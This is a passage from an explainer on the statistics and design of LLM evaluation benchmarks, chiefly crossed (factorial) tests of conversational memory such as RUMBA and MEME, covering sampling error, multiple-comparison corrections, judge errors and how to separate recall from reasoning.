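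All of these figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions often share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems generated from templates. The average score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical LLM evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. To account for related items, it estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

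For RUMBA, the corresponding remedy would be to resample whole dialogues, but Shevtsova and colleagues resample individual questions, so their intervals for overall scores may be too narrow. The effect on comparisons between cells is less clear. If a dialogue contributes questions to every cell and is hard throughout, it lowers all the cell scores, and much of its difficulty cancels out when the analyst subtracts one cell's score from another's.

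### Matched questions and repeated answers

Matched versions are designed to take advantage of this cancellation. The analyst calculates the interaction within each set of four versions and then averages over the sets. Miller points out that pairing reduces the variance only to the extent that scores are correlated. Pairing works well if a fact that is hard to find in one version is also hard to find in the others.

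Matching does not remove the randomness in a model's answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this prediction noise, and calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with scores near 50% typically have to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if the analyst treats their results as unrelated. Pairing the results by problem lowers the required difference to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

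The same approach works for an interaction. Suppose, as in one of Miller's examples, that the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. If the chances for matched versions have a correlation of r, and the model answers every version K times, the number of questions needed per cell for an interval of plus or minus 5 points is:

n = (1.96/0.05)² × 4 × [(1 − r)/12 + 1/(6K)]

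| Design | Questions per cell |
|---|---|
| Unmatched, one answer each | 1,537 |
| Matched (r = 0.75), one answer each | 1,152 |
| Unmatched, ten answers each | 615 |
| Matched (r = 0.75), ten answers each | 230 |

Matching alone saves only a quarter of the questions, because most of the remaining noise comes from the model's answers. Matching and repetition together reduce the total for four cells from about 6,150 questions to 920, which is fewer than RUMBA has. The correlation of 0.75 is plausible, because Qiu found that templates account for about three-quarters of the variation in success on GSM-Symbolic. But it is optimistic, because versions that differ in a factor may be less alike than problems from one template.

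### Testing many interactions

A large grid allows many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. RUMBA's 17 semantic types form 136 pairs, and an analyst could test whether spreading the evidence over several sessions harms one type in a pair more than the other. Even if it harmed all types equally, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would produce about seven false positives on average.

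Shevtsova and colleagues use the Holm correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect.) With m tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one misses its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. With 136 tests, the first threshold is below 0.0004, and a confidence interval that strict needs about 3.3 times as many questions as a 95% interval of the same width.

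The correction should cover every comparison the analyst made, including the uninteresting ones. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing models that, by default, applies the Holm correction or a more lenient alternative to all pairs of models. Replication is another safeguard. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) crossed four factors and did not correct its first round of results. It treated those results as hypotheses and required the effects to reappear at full scale, and then with new models and data.

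Analysts can also go wrong by comparing significance levels instead of effects. Spreading the evidence may have a significant effect on atemporal questions but not on temporal ones even if the two effects are the same size, because the temporal cells are smaller and their estimates noisier. An interaction test has to examine the difference between the effects. Shevtsova and colleagues report the session effect separately for temporal and atemporal questions, which does not test that difference.

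### A formal test: Legal RAG Bench

*Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) tested interactions directly in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and an LLM uses the passages it finds to write an answer. The search uses an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings.

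One study crossed three embedding models with two LLMs and put the same 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, to all six combinations. Because the factors are parts of the system rather than properties of the questions, nobody had to write matched questions for each cell. The outcomes included correctness and groundedness, which is whether the retrieved passages support the answer.

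| Embedding model | Correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct, GPT-5.2 | Grounded, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grounded, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 95% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 77% | 76% | 96% | 87% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 75% | 73% | 92% | 82% |

Butler and Butler fitted a regression to the individual answers:

y = α + β + γ + δ + ε

In this equation, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and α, β and γ are the contributions of the question, the embedding model and the LLM. The interaction term δ is specific to each pairing of embedding model and LLM, and ε is the remaining noise. The standard errors account for the six answers to each question being correlated.

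The choice of embedding model had a large effect on correctness (p < 0.001). Neither the choice of LLM (p = 0.499) nor the interaction between the two (p = 0.962) had a significant effect. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2 lowered correctness by one or two points whichever embedding model the system used.

For groundedness, the interaction between LLM and embedding model was significant (p = 0.017). GPT-5.2 scored 9 and 10 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro with two of the embedding models, but 2 points higher with Kanon 2 Embedder. The gap between the LLMs changed by 11 points between Text Embedding 3 Large and Kanon 2 Embedder, with a standard error of 5.2. A single ranking of the two LLMs on groundedness would therefore be misleading.

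Both findings are uncertain. The high p-value for correctness means only that the data are compatible with no interaction, and an experiment with 100 questions could easily miss an interaction of 5 points. It does not establish Butler and Butler's conclusion that gains in correctness from the two components are additive, so that a developer can choose the best of each. Butler and Butler also tested for interactions in groundedness and in answers that were both correct and grounded. With a Holm correction across the three tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0167 to be significant, and the p-value for groundedness was 0.017.

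Matching the questions across cells also did little to make this comparison more precise. The reported standard error for the 11-point difference was 5.2 points, and four unrelated sets of 100 questions would have given about 4.8. Presumably the ungrounded answers fell on different questions in different cells, so there was little shared difficulty to cancel out.

Butler and Butler also disclose a commercial interest. They founded Isaacus, the company that makes Kanon 2 Embedder and sponsored the benchmark. They released the code, data and results, so others can repeat the analysis.

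### What else can differ between cells?

A significance test accounts only for chance variation. If the cells also differ in ways the designer did not intend, adding questions will make the estimate more precise but will not remove the resulting bias.

One such difference is the mix of question types. In RUMBA, 39% of temporal questions are reasoning questions, compared with 13% of atemporal ones. Models do worse on reasoning, so part of the gap between temporal and atemporal scores may come from this mix rather than from time. A fairer comparison would compare date extraction with atemporal extraction, and temporal reasoning with atemporal reasoning.

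Qiu found a similar effect in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Differences between projects accounted for 3.4% of the variation in a typical system's results, but 1.2% after adjusting for how often other systems solved each task. In a factorial benchmark, this kind of adjustment can remove the effect under study, because a factor such as number of sessions may lower scores by making questions harder. With matched questions, an analyst can instead adjust for the difficulty of the easiest version in each set.

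Questions in combined cells also tend to be longer and to need more evidence. To answer "How many times did I see my nephew while painting the walls?", a model has to find when the painting started, when it ended and every meeting in between. A designer can keep the number of facts constant, as in the baking example, or record question length and the number of facts and include both in the regression. Answer format also affects scores, because a model that guesses will be right about half the time on "Am I a Germanist?" and almost never on "What's my dog's name?" A cell with many yes-or-no questions will therefore have an inflated score.

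Some labels are open to dispute even after careful checking. In one RUMBA example, the user loves roses, later prefers cacti, and later still prefers lilies. Shevtsova and colleagues class "What are my favorite plants?" as atemporal, although answering it requires working out which remark came last. A system can also pass questions about deleted information without ever having stored it, because the correct response is that there is no such information. An evaluator could catch this by asking for the fact before the user deletes it.

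Random labelling errors make interactions look smaller. Suppose the four cells are equal in size and 10% of the questions labelled as each level of a factor belong to the other level. The measured main effect of that factor is then 80% of the true one. If both factors have independent errors at this rate, the measured interaction is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the true one.

Errors by AI judges can shrink an interaction or create one. Suppose the true scores are 95%, 90%, 85% and, in the combined cell, 80%, so there is no interaction. If the judge rejects a tenth of the correct answers in the combined cell and makes no errors elsewhere, that cell's score falls to 72%, creating an interaction of −8 points. Combined questions may be especially vulnerable because their answers often have several parts. A linguist who reviewed the verdicts of POLLUX, RUMBA's judge for Russian, found 37 acceptable answers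 with failing grades. POLLUX had failed 32 of them as incomplete.

The judges also tended to err in opposite directions. POLLUX wrongly failed 37 answers and wrongly passed 21, while DeepSeek-R1, the judge for English, wrongly failed 11 and wrongly passed 36. Out of 1,543 questions, these errors lower the Russian score by 1.0 point and raise the English score by 1.6. Shevtsova and colleagues report a 1.7-point advantage in English for systems given the full dialogue, though they treat the comparison with caution. If these errors are typical, they could account for the whole advantage.

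Butler and Butler used GPT-5.2 both as the judge and as one of the two competing LLMs. Their internal review found that its judgments were 99% accurate overall, but the errors could still be concentrated in one cell. An evaluator can check this by having people regrade a random sample of answers from each cell.

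## Why ask for recall and reasoning separately?

Suppose a user tells an assistant that their train leaves at 14:10 and, in another chat, that the walk to the station takes 25 minutes. "When does my train leave?" is a recall variant, because the assistant only has to find a stated fact. "When do I have to leave home?" is a reasoning variant, because the assistant has to work out the answer, 13:45, from both facts. With both variants in every cell, an evaluator can see whether a condition such as a long history makes facts harder to find, harder to use, or both.

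The recall variant doesn't require subtraction, but the reasoning variant requires both recall and subtraction, so a wrong answer to it could come from either step. If the assistant answers 13:50, it may have misremembered the walk as 20 minutes or got the subtraction wrong. To narrow this down, the evaluator needs a recall question for each fact the reasoning variant uses, which here means also asking how long the walk takes.

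### The four possible outcomes

| Recall | Reasoning | Usual explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model found the facts and worked out the answer | It guessed, or it had memorised the answer |
| Right | Wrong | The inference failed | The system found the facts for the recall question but not for the reasoning question |
| Wrong | Right | The model guessed or took a shortcut | The recall question was badly worded, or the model inferred the answer from other facts |
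| Wrong | Wrong | The model lacked the facts | It might have failed at the inference too, but the test cannot show this |

Guessing can produce all four outcomes. A model that picks at random from four answer options gets both variants right 6% of the time, only the recall variant 19%, only the reasoning variant 19%, and neither 56%.

Multiple-choice questions also let a model recognise an answer that it could not produce. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct option with "none of the above" on one science benchmark and one maths benchmark. Across six models, with and without instructions to reason step by step, accuracy fell by a median of 34.6 points. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. A model that had worked out the answer should have chosen "none of the above" when that answer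 was missing, although a general tendency to avoid that option could explain part of the drop.

The two average scores alone don't show how often each of these outcomes occurs. The gap between the averages equals the share of recall-only items minus the share of reasoning-only items. A gap of 10 points could mean 10% recall-only and 0% reasoning-only, or 30% and 20%. The second case would suggest a lot of guessing or some faulty questions.

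Reasoning variants are also harder to mark. *MemFail* (2026), a test of memory systems, includes the fact that Marek gives his carved wooden coin only to people who have been his friends for at least seven years. The user has known him for eight years and asks whether he will give them the coin. The reference answer is yes, so the model's reply, "Probably — but not guaranteed", counts as a reasoning failure. But the model's answer is better than the reference, because seven years of friendship is necessary but not sufficient for getting the coin.

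### Facts that a system has but does not fetch

When an assistant fetches only the stored memories that resemble the current question, a recall-only outcome can arise before the model starts to reason.

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 125 personal facts with a direct question and an indirect one. In one task, a user with a tree-nut allergy later asks for a macaron recipe. The assistant should warn the user because macarons contain almond flour, but the request shares no words or topic with the allergy.

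The researchers inserted each fact into a long conversation history and tested six memory systems, each with two search methods. When asked directly, the systems recalled the fact between 76% and 100% of the time, but they applied it to the indirect question at most 14.4% of the time. GPT-5-mini, the model underlying the systems, got 84.0% of the indirect questions right when the researchers put the fact in its prompt. According to an AI judge, the material A-Mem fetched for the indirect question contained the fact in only 12.0% of cases, even though A-Mem had perfect direct recall with one of the search methods. So in most cases where A-Mem could recall the fact but didn't apply it, its search had failed to find the fact.

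These figures show how severe the problem can be, not how often users encounter it, because Li and colleagues discarded the 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks in which the fact too closely resembled the question. The 84.0% is also a generous estimate of the model's reasoning, since including a single personal fact in the prompt hints that it matters. When the researchers kept a user profile always visible instead, the score was 68.8%.

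Some of the correct answers to indirect questions did not depend on memory. A simple search baseline retrieved the relevant fact for only one of the 125 questions but gave acceptable answers to 12. An assistant that adds a nut warning to every macaron recipe would pass that task without knowing about the allergy. An evaluator could measure how often this happens by asking the indirect questions with no personal facts in the history.

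Systems that recall equally well can still differ in how well they use what they recall. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) tested whether AI characters could state facts from earlier dialogue and act on them in a later scene. MindMem, the memory system the paper introduces, performed best but still scored 20.1 points lower on using facts than on stating them. In the 36 scenes for which all four systems had stated every relevant fact correctly, MindMem still led the next best system on using those facts by 19.4 points, or seven scenes.

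Researchers can also sort errors by checking whether the system retrieved the evidence. The share of errors caused by failed retrieval varies widely. In *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026), it was 27.2% on LoCoMo but only 3.2% on a version of LongMemEval. *GroupMemBench* (2026), which tests memory of group conversations, reports retrieval failures on 41–79% of questions and reasoning failures on 7–24%, and concludes that retrieval is the bottleneck.

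This method understates reasoning problems, because a question with missing evidence never tests the model's reasoning. Suppose retrieval fails on 60% of questions and reasoning on 15%, both within the ranges in *GroupMemBench*. The system then has the evidence for at most 40% of the questions, and it reasons wrongly on more than a third of those. Better retrieval would help this system but also expose more reasoning failures.

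### Supplying the facts

Instead of asking for the facts separately, an evaluator can give them to the model and see how much the reasoning score improves. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) does this with problems that PhD students wrote from recent theoretical papers in their own fields. Each problem comes with a list of the concepts needed to solve it, documents that contain those concepts, and distractor documents on similar topics that don't. The researchers gave 14 models the same problems under four conditions:

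| The model receives | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 55.9% | 65.8% | 64.2% | 49.3% |
| The problem and the needed concepts | 75.4% | 83.8% | 80.9% | 72.4% |
| The problem and related documents | 62.9% | 71.4% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| The problem, related documents and distractors | 51.2% | 71.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Supplying the concepts raised the average by 19.5 points. Supplying them inside documents, where the model had to find them, raised it by only 7.0 points. Adding distractors then lowered the average by 11.7 points, and 12 of the 14 models did worse with the full set of documents than with none. Distractors affected some models much more than others, lowering Gemini 3 Pro's score by 14.6 points and GPT-5.2's by 0.3.

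Even with the concepts supplied, 24.6% of answers were wrong. The way the researchers selected problems makes this figure overstate how often reasoning alone fails. They tried each problem three times on an existing model with the concepts supplied, and normally kept it only if the model failed at least once and succeeded at least once. This removed most of the problems that become easy once a model has the concepts.

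The same screening required the model to fail all three attempts without the concepts, which was meant to exclude problems that models could solve from memory. Yet the 14 models averaged 55.9% with no help. Some may have recalled more than the screening model did, or derived the missing concepts. The first condition therefore tests recall and reasoning together, and the gap between the two conditions understates how much the problems depend on the concepts.

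The document conditions may also involve more than finding relevant text and ignoring distractors. The researchers cut the middle out of long inputs, shortening them to about 30,000 characters by default. If they applied this limit to all the documents together, adding distractors could have pushed out some of the relevant text. An evaluator could separate the two effects by adding distractors to the list of concepts, which none of the four conditions does.

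### Using memory to guide actions

Answering a question is a fairly easy test of whether a system can use what it remembers. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MemoryArena, which tests agents (AI systems that take actions such as searching a shop and buying things). Each task is a chain of steps in separate sessions, and later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent buys a camera in one session and must choose a lens that fits it in the next. In the travel tasks, one person's itinerary is already fixed, and five to eight others join the trip with requests such as dinner with Rebecca on the second day or a hotel rated higher than hers.

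He and colleagues tested 12 agent set-ups. Some kept the agent's whole history in the prompt, and others relied on search or a separate memory system. Averaged over five domains, the set-ups completed between 12% and 23% of tasks. The best results by domain were 60% in physics, 32% in maths, 28% in web search, 12% in shopping and 0% in travel planning. He and colleagues contrast these scores with results on recall benchmarks such as LoCoMo, where current memory systems score close to the maximum.

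The contrast shows that a high recall score doesn't guarantee success at long tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from using memory. LoCoMo and MemoryArena cover different material, and the maths and physics tasks, which follow derivations in research papers, would be hard even with perfect notes. The scoring is also strict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 79% of the individual purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the six-item bundles. Even with an independent 79% chance of getting each purchase right, it would complete only 24% of bundles.

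Agents with the whole history in their prompts also failed most tasks, so lost information cannot be the only problem. Comparing the same step with and without a reminder of the relevant facts, such as which camera the agent bought, would more fairly measure how much relying on memory hurts performance.

*MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) later compared four memory set-ups using the same small model, GPT-5-mini. The best averaged 20.5% and the next best 13.6%. None completed a travel task, and only one set-up completed any of the 150 shopping tasks. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the low scores may reflect the limits of the models more than those of memory systems.

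### Do models recall and reason with different parts?

If a model uses different parts for recall and reasoning, damaging the parts used for one should leave the other mostly intact. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, using pairs of prompts generated from the same facts about countries, capitals and continents. One recall prompt is "What is the capital of France?" Its reasoning partner states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The full set of 30 recall and 30 reasoning prompts also drew on puzzles in which the model must infer the grammar of an unfamiliar language.

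The researchers identified the parts of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that responded most to each type of prompt, and then disabled them:

| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall-related | −15 points | −2 points |
| Reasoning-related | −3 points | −14 points |
| Random selection of equal size | −2 points | −2 points |

The pattern suggests that the two abilities are partly separate in this model. It is weak evidence about language models in general, because a 15-point drop on 30 prompts is a difference of only four or five answers.

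The sample pair also shows how hard it is to match the variants. The reasoning prompt is nearly three times as long, so some parts of the model may respond to its length. It also supplies both facts, but a model that remembers that Paris is in Europe can answer without them. The recall prompt asks for the capital, while the reasoning question depends on the continent. A better pair would first state the facts about an invented country, then ask for the country's continent in the recall variant and its capital's continent in the reasoning variant.

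### A boundary or a scale?

Wang and colleagues place recall and reasoning on a scale of how much a model has to transform the information it uses. Looking up a departure time takes almost no transformation, while comparing, calculating and tracking changes take more. They sorted 24 benchmarks by which of the two each mainly requires, putting eight in a knowledge group and 16 in a reasoning group, but acknowledged that many require both. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is in the reasoning group but also requires a lot of specialist knowledge. Some questions in SciQ, a simpler science benchmark in the knowledge group, require an inference.

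Measurements inside the models also fit a scale better than a sharp boundary between knowledge and reasoning. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the correct option from a model's internal state before it answered. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best classifier beat a baseline that always chose the most common option by 69 points on SciQ and 22 on BioMixQA, a biomedical benchmark in the knowledge group. On the reasoning benchmarks, it beat the baseline by 18 points on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA. The margins were larger on the knowledge benchmarks, as expected, but BioMixQA was much closer to LogiQA than to SciQ.

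*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) draws firmer distinctions, but it classifies ways of solving a question rather than the questions themselves. Memorisation is reproducing a text almost exactly, and comprehension is answering from learned associations. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps, in which each result affects what the model does next and when it stops. The same question can require reasoning from one model and something close to recall from another. A model that has seen only three school maths problems of a certain kind may have to reason through the next one, while a model that has seen 10,000 may just complete a familiar pattern.

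The two papers treat CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, differently. Wang and colleagues put it in the reasoning group. Nwadike and colleagues use it to illustrate comprehension, with a question about where Sammy might go to be around people. A model could choose the answer, "populated areas", because "populated" is related to "people".

Recall can also require thinking. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original context, and as recalled if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without thinking first. With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly. The test is strict because missing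 any one of the four questions makes a fact count as not recalled.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two reasons thinking helps a model answer simple factual questions. Writing more text gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the text says, and mentioning related facts makes the right fact easier to retrieve.

Studies differ on which questions benefit from step-by-step thinking. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its scores on two sets of factual questions by 1.1 and 1.3 points but did not help on maths. Wang and colleagues found a median gain of 3.6 points on reasoning benchmarks across 16 models, and no significant change on knowledge benchmarks. One possible explanation for the difference is that models trained to reason already do so on maths problems without being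 told. In any case, an evaluator can't classify a question as reasoning just because thinking improves the score.

A benchmark designer can avoid much of this difficulty by defining the variants by the material instead of the model's inner workings. A question is a recall variant if the material states the answer, and a reasoning variant if the answer has to be worked out from it. This definition is the same for every model tested. Using invented or private facts, such as one user's train times, makes memorised answers unlikely. The designer can also turn the distinction into a scale by adding steps. "When do I have to leave home?" takes one subtraction, and adding a ten-minute stop for coffee makes it two.

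Whether a model reasoned its way to an answer is a separate question. Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking whether the model's written steps are correct and whether changing one of them changes the answer. If an evaluator changes the walk from 25 to 40 minutes in those steps and the model still answers 13:45, the answer probably didn't come from them.

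## What have crossed tests of conversational memory found?

An assistant can use earlier conversations in two main ways. A full-history system puts every past message into the prompt and leaves the model to find what matters. This takes a lot of computation, because the model processes the whole history for every question, and it stops working once the history exceeds the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once). A memory system avoids both problems by saving material from each conversation in a store, searching the store when a question arrives, and giving the answering model only the few pieces that look most relevant. However, it may fail to save or find the right fact.

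Shevtsova and colleagues tested seven full-history models and six memory systems on RUMBA. The longest dialogue has more than 400,000 tokens, so they chose full-history models with context windows of about a million tokens or more. The memory systems all pass ten retrieved memories to the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, but differ in what they store. Simple RAG keeps the original messages, while cortex, memOS, graphiti and two versions of mem0 have a language model extract or reorganise the facts before storing them.

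Overall scores ranged from 35% for mem0g, a version of mem0 that stores facts as a graph without dates, to 84% for GPT-5.4 with the full history. The best memory system, memOS, scored 70% in English. Developers have released stronger models since, so the differences between question types are more informative than the overall scores.

### RUMBA's main effects

The table shows how many points easier the first kind of question was than the second.

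| Comparison | Memory systems, Russian | Memory systems, English | Full history, Russian | Full history, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session or several | 20.7 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Atemporal or temporal | 2.1 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Explicit or implicit time | 19.0 | 21.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| Extraction or reasoning | 14.2 | 12.2 | 14.2 | 9.4 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 2.1-point one. The largest is between explicit times and implicit ones such as "yesterday". It overlaps with the difference in the last row, because RUMBA classifies many questions with explicit dates as extraction and many with implicit ones as reasoning. The difference between one session and several may also partly reflect the number of facts needed to answer.

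These figures are main effects, so they rank the difficulties but leave open whether any two make each other worse.

### Several sessions and dates together

Shevtsova and colleagues also published scores for all four combinations of sessions and time, so readers can check whether the losses are additive. The last column shows the expected score for temporal questions about several sessions if they were.

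| Systems | One session, atemporal | Several sessions, atemporal | One session, temporal | Several sessions, temporal | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, Russian | 69.0% | 47.8% | 67.2% | 43.5% | 46.0% |
| Memory, English | 70.0% | 44.9% | 60.4% | 40.1% | 35.3% |
| Full history, Russian | 78.6% | 55.5% | 71.5% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| Full history, English | 80.1% | 57.1% | 73.3% | 51.8% | 50.2% |

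The prediction is exactly right for full-history systems in Russian. The other three predictions are off by 1.5 to 5 points, some too high and some too low. Combining the published confidence intervals gives an uncertainty of about ±7 points for each interaction, so none of these errors is distinguishable from chance. The test could easily have missed a moderate interaction, because only an interaction of about 10 points or more would have at least an 80% chance of being detected.

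Scaling by relative losses works about as well, with predictions of 46.6%, 38.7%, 50.5% and 52.2%. The plain product of the two separate scores is 9 to 13 points too low, as expected, because it counts some failures twice. The minimum of the two scores is 4 to 7 points too high.

Temporal questions about several sessions are the hardest of the four combinations in every row, but that alone isn't evidence of an interaction. Shevtsova and colleagues blur this distinction in a case study of Claude Sonnet 4.6, where they suggest that the model's main weakness is the combination of temporal questions with scattered evidence. The model scored lowest on that combination (66.9% in Russian and 66.2% in English), but adding the separate losses from each difficulty already predicts 68.2% and 69.7%. Those separate losses therefore explain most of the low score, and combining the difficulties lowers it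 by at most 3.5 points more, with an uncertainty of about 10 points.

### When does the full history help?

On average, full-history systems beat memory systems by 11.9 points in Russian and 15.1 in English. Much of that lead comes from stronger answering models, such as GPT-5.4. When GPT-4.1-mini reads the full history, the lead over the average memory system falls to 4.3 points in Russian and 8.6 in English.

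Even that average is misleading, because it includes some very weak memory systems. In Russian, GPT-4.1-mini scored 60.1% with the full history and 68.9% with the ten memories that simple RAG retrieved. Cortex and memOS also beat the full history in Russian, and memOS beat it in English too. A short selection that contains the right facts can evidently be easier to use than the full history, which fits the LongMemEval finding that irrelevant sessions sharply lower scores.

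The next table crosses the type of system with four properties of the questions. The first two columns of figures show how many points full-history systems lead by on each of the two kinds of question being compared. The table compares whole families of systems, which use different answering models.

| Kinds of question | Lead in Russian | Lead in English | Change, Russian | Change, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
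| One session, then several | 12.7, 10.5 | 15.3, 14.8 | −2.2 (± 2.9) | −0.5 (± 2.9) |
| Atemporal, then temporal | 8.8, 4.6 | 10.9, 12.4 | −4.3 (± 3.2) | +1.5 (± 3.3) |
| Explicit, then implicit time | 12.9, 1.8 | 16.7, 8.5 | −11.0 (± 7.3) | −8.2 (± 8.5) |
| Extraction, then abstention | 13.1, 0.7 | 16.0, 1.1 | −12.4 (± 3.8) | −14.9 (± 3.3) |

The ranges for sessions come from interaction tests by Shevtsova and colleagues, and the other ranges follow from their published intervals. The two middle rows leave out mem0g because it stores no dates, and this omission is why the English lead is below 15.1 points on both temporal and atemporal questions.

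The first row shows no sign that a memory system struggles especially with several sessions, even though it has to retrieve several pieces of evidence. There is no clear interaction with time in English either. In Russian, the full history helps less on temporal questions than on atemporal ones, and this difference remains significant after a Holm correction across all eight changes in the table.

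The full history also helps less when the time is implicit, as in "yesterday". This difference is significant in Russian and narrowly misses significance in English, though only 69 questions have implicit times. The mix of extraction and reasoning questions is unlikely to explain it, because the full history's lead is at least as large on reasoning as on extraction. Having every message doesn't seem to make implicit times much easier to interpret.

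The largest interaction involves abstention questions, which have no answer in the dialogue. Full-history systems lead by 13 to 16 points on extraction but by only about one point on abstention, probably because a memory system can pass an abstention question by finding nothing, even if it would also have missed an answer that was there. Including these questions in an overall score therefore makes poor retrieval look less harmful.

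The language of the test can reverse the ranking of two systems. In Russian, cortex scores 8.2 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini reading the full history, but in English it scores 7.1 points lower. Averaged over the two languages, cortex scores 62.0% and GPT-4.1-mini 61.5%, so a developer who saw only the averages would consider them about equal.

The cause is unclear, because the judge and the embedding model also changed with the language, and the English dialogues are machine translations. The judge is probably not the whole explanation, because cortex's lead also shrinks, from 9.1 points in Russian to 0.6 in English, on a cruder measure that uses no judge and counts words shared with the reference answer. Changing the embedding model is not a sufficient explanation either, because MemOS had the same change and its lead over the full history barely moved, from 6.7 to 7.1 points.

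### Facts that change and depend on one another

RUMBA has questions about changed facts, but it doesn't separately vary whether one change affects other facts. *MEME* (2026) does this by crossing the number of entities (one or several) with whether the facts stay the same or change. An entity is an item of information with a value, such as the user's employer or medication. The benchmark has 684 questions about 100 generated histories of about 35,000 tokens each, and uses invented names so that models cannot answer from general knowledge.

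| | Facts stay the same | Facts change |
|---|---|---|
| One entity | Exact recall: 62% | Tracking: 35%; deletion: 17% |
| Several entities | Aggregation: 23% | Cascade: 3%; absence: 2% |

The scores are averages over six memory systems that use GPT-4.1-mini. Exact recall means repeating a long statement word for word, and aggregation means collecting facts from separate sessions, such as everything the user does in their free time. Tracking requires a system to list a fact's successive values in order, and deletion requires it to stop reporting a fact after the user asks it to.

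The hardest tasks involve dependencies. In a cascade question, for example, the user says that if their health condition changes, their exercise routine will become yoga twice a week. They later mention that their tendinitis has cleared up, and the system must infer that the routine is now yoga. An absence question also has a dependency but doesn't give a new value. If the user's commute depends on where they live and they then move, the correct answer is that the commute is uncertain.

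Averaging the two tasks in each right-hand cell gives 26% for one changing entity and 2.5% for several. Moving from one entity to several lowers the score by 31 points on average, and moving from stable to changing facts lowers it by 28. Adding the separate losses would predict 23 + 26 − 62 = −13% for the combination, which is impossible. The interaction is therefore about +15 points, but this is because a score cannot fall below zero, not because the two difficulties offset each other. Combining the losses as proportions predicts 9.6%, and combining them in log-odds predicts 6.0%, so on those scales the combination is worse than expected. The direction of the interaction depends on the scale, but the systems almost always fail when there are several changing entities.

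The cells also differ in ways other than the two factors. Exact recall tests verbatim memory and tracking requires an ordered list, so no task is just another task with changing facts or more entities added. Scoring is stricter for deletion, cascade and absence, which require correct answers both before and after the change.

Without the rule, a system could get credit for not knowing something it had never stored, as with RUMBA's questions about deleted facts. In one test of a simple search system, *MEME* compared histories with no filler, 32,000 tokens of filler and 128,000 tokens. The rule kept absence scores between 10% and 14%. Without it, they would have risen from 16% to 39% and then 63% as the system found less.

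Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91% across the six task types when the prompt contained only the relevant facts, so the tasks are feasible. To test whether a stronger model could also manage the memory, the researchers varied both the model that writes to the store and the memory system in a crossed design, using 20 of the histories and keeping the answering model fixed.

| Memory system | Cascade, GPT-4.1-mini | Cascade, Opus 4.7 | Absence, GPT-4.1-mini | Absence, Opus 4.7 |
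|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-flat | 0% | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Graphiti | 3% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Opus, the stronger model, improved results only with MD-flat, which keeps its notes in a single text file. Opus wrote each dependency as a rule, and when a change arrived, it followed the rule and recorded the new value. Mem0 and graphiti break what the user says into separate facts or relations, which loses the wording of the rules. Testing Opus with either of those systems alone would have suggested that model strength hardly matters here.

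The overall MD-flat score rose from 43% to 55%, at about 23 times the cost. Deletion improved by 60 points, but tracking fell by 50 because Opus reorganised the notes and lost some of the history. A developer whose users often ask about past values could be worse off with the more expensive system.

GPT-5 scored 28% on absence in the same position, partly because it discarded information. When one user moved house, it replaced 32 entries with four new ones. This removed the old commute along with everything else, so the answering model correctly responded that the commute was unknown. The before-and-after rule did not catch this because the system had stored the commute until the move.

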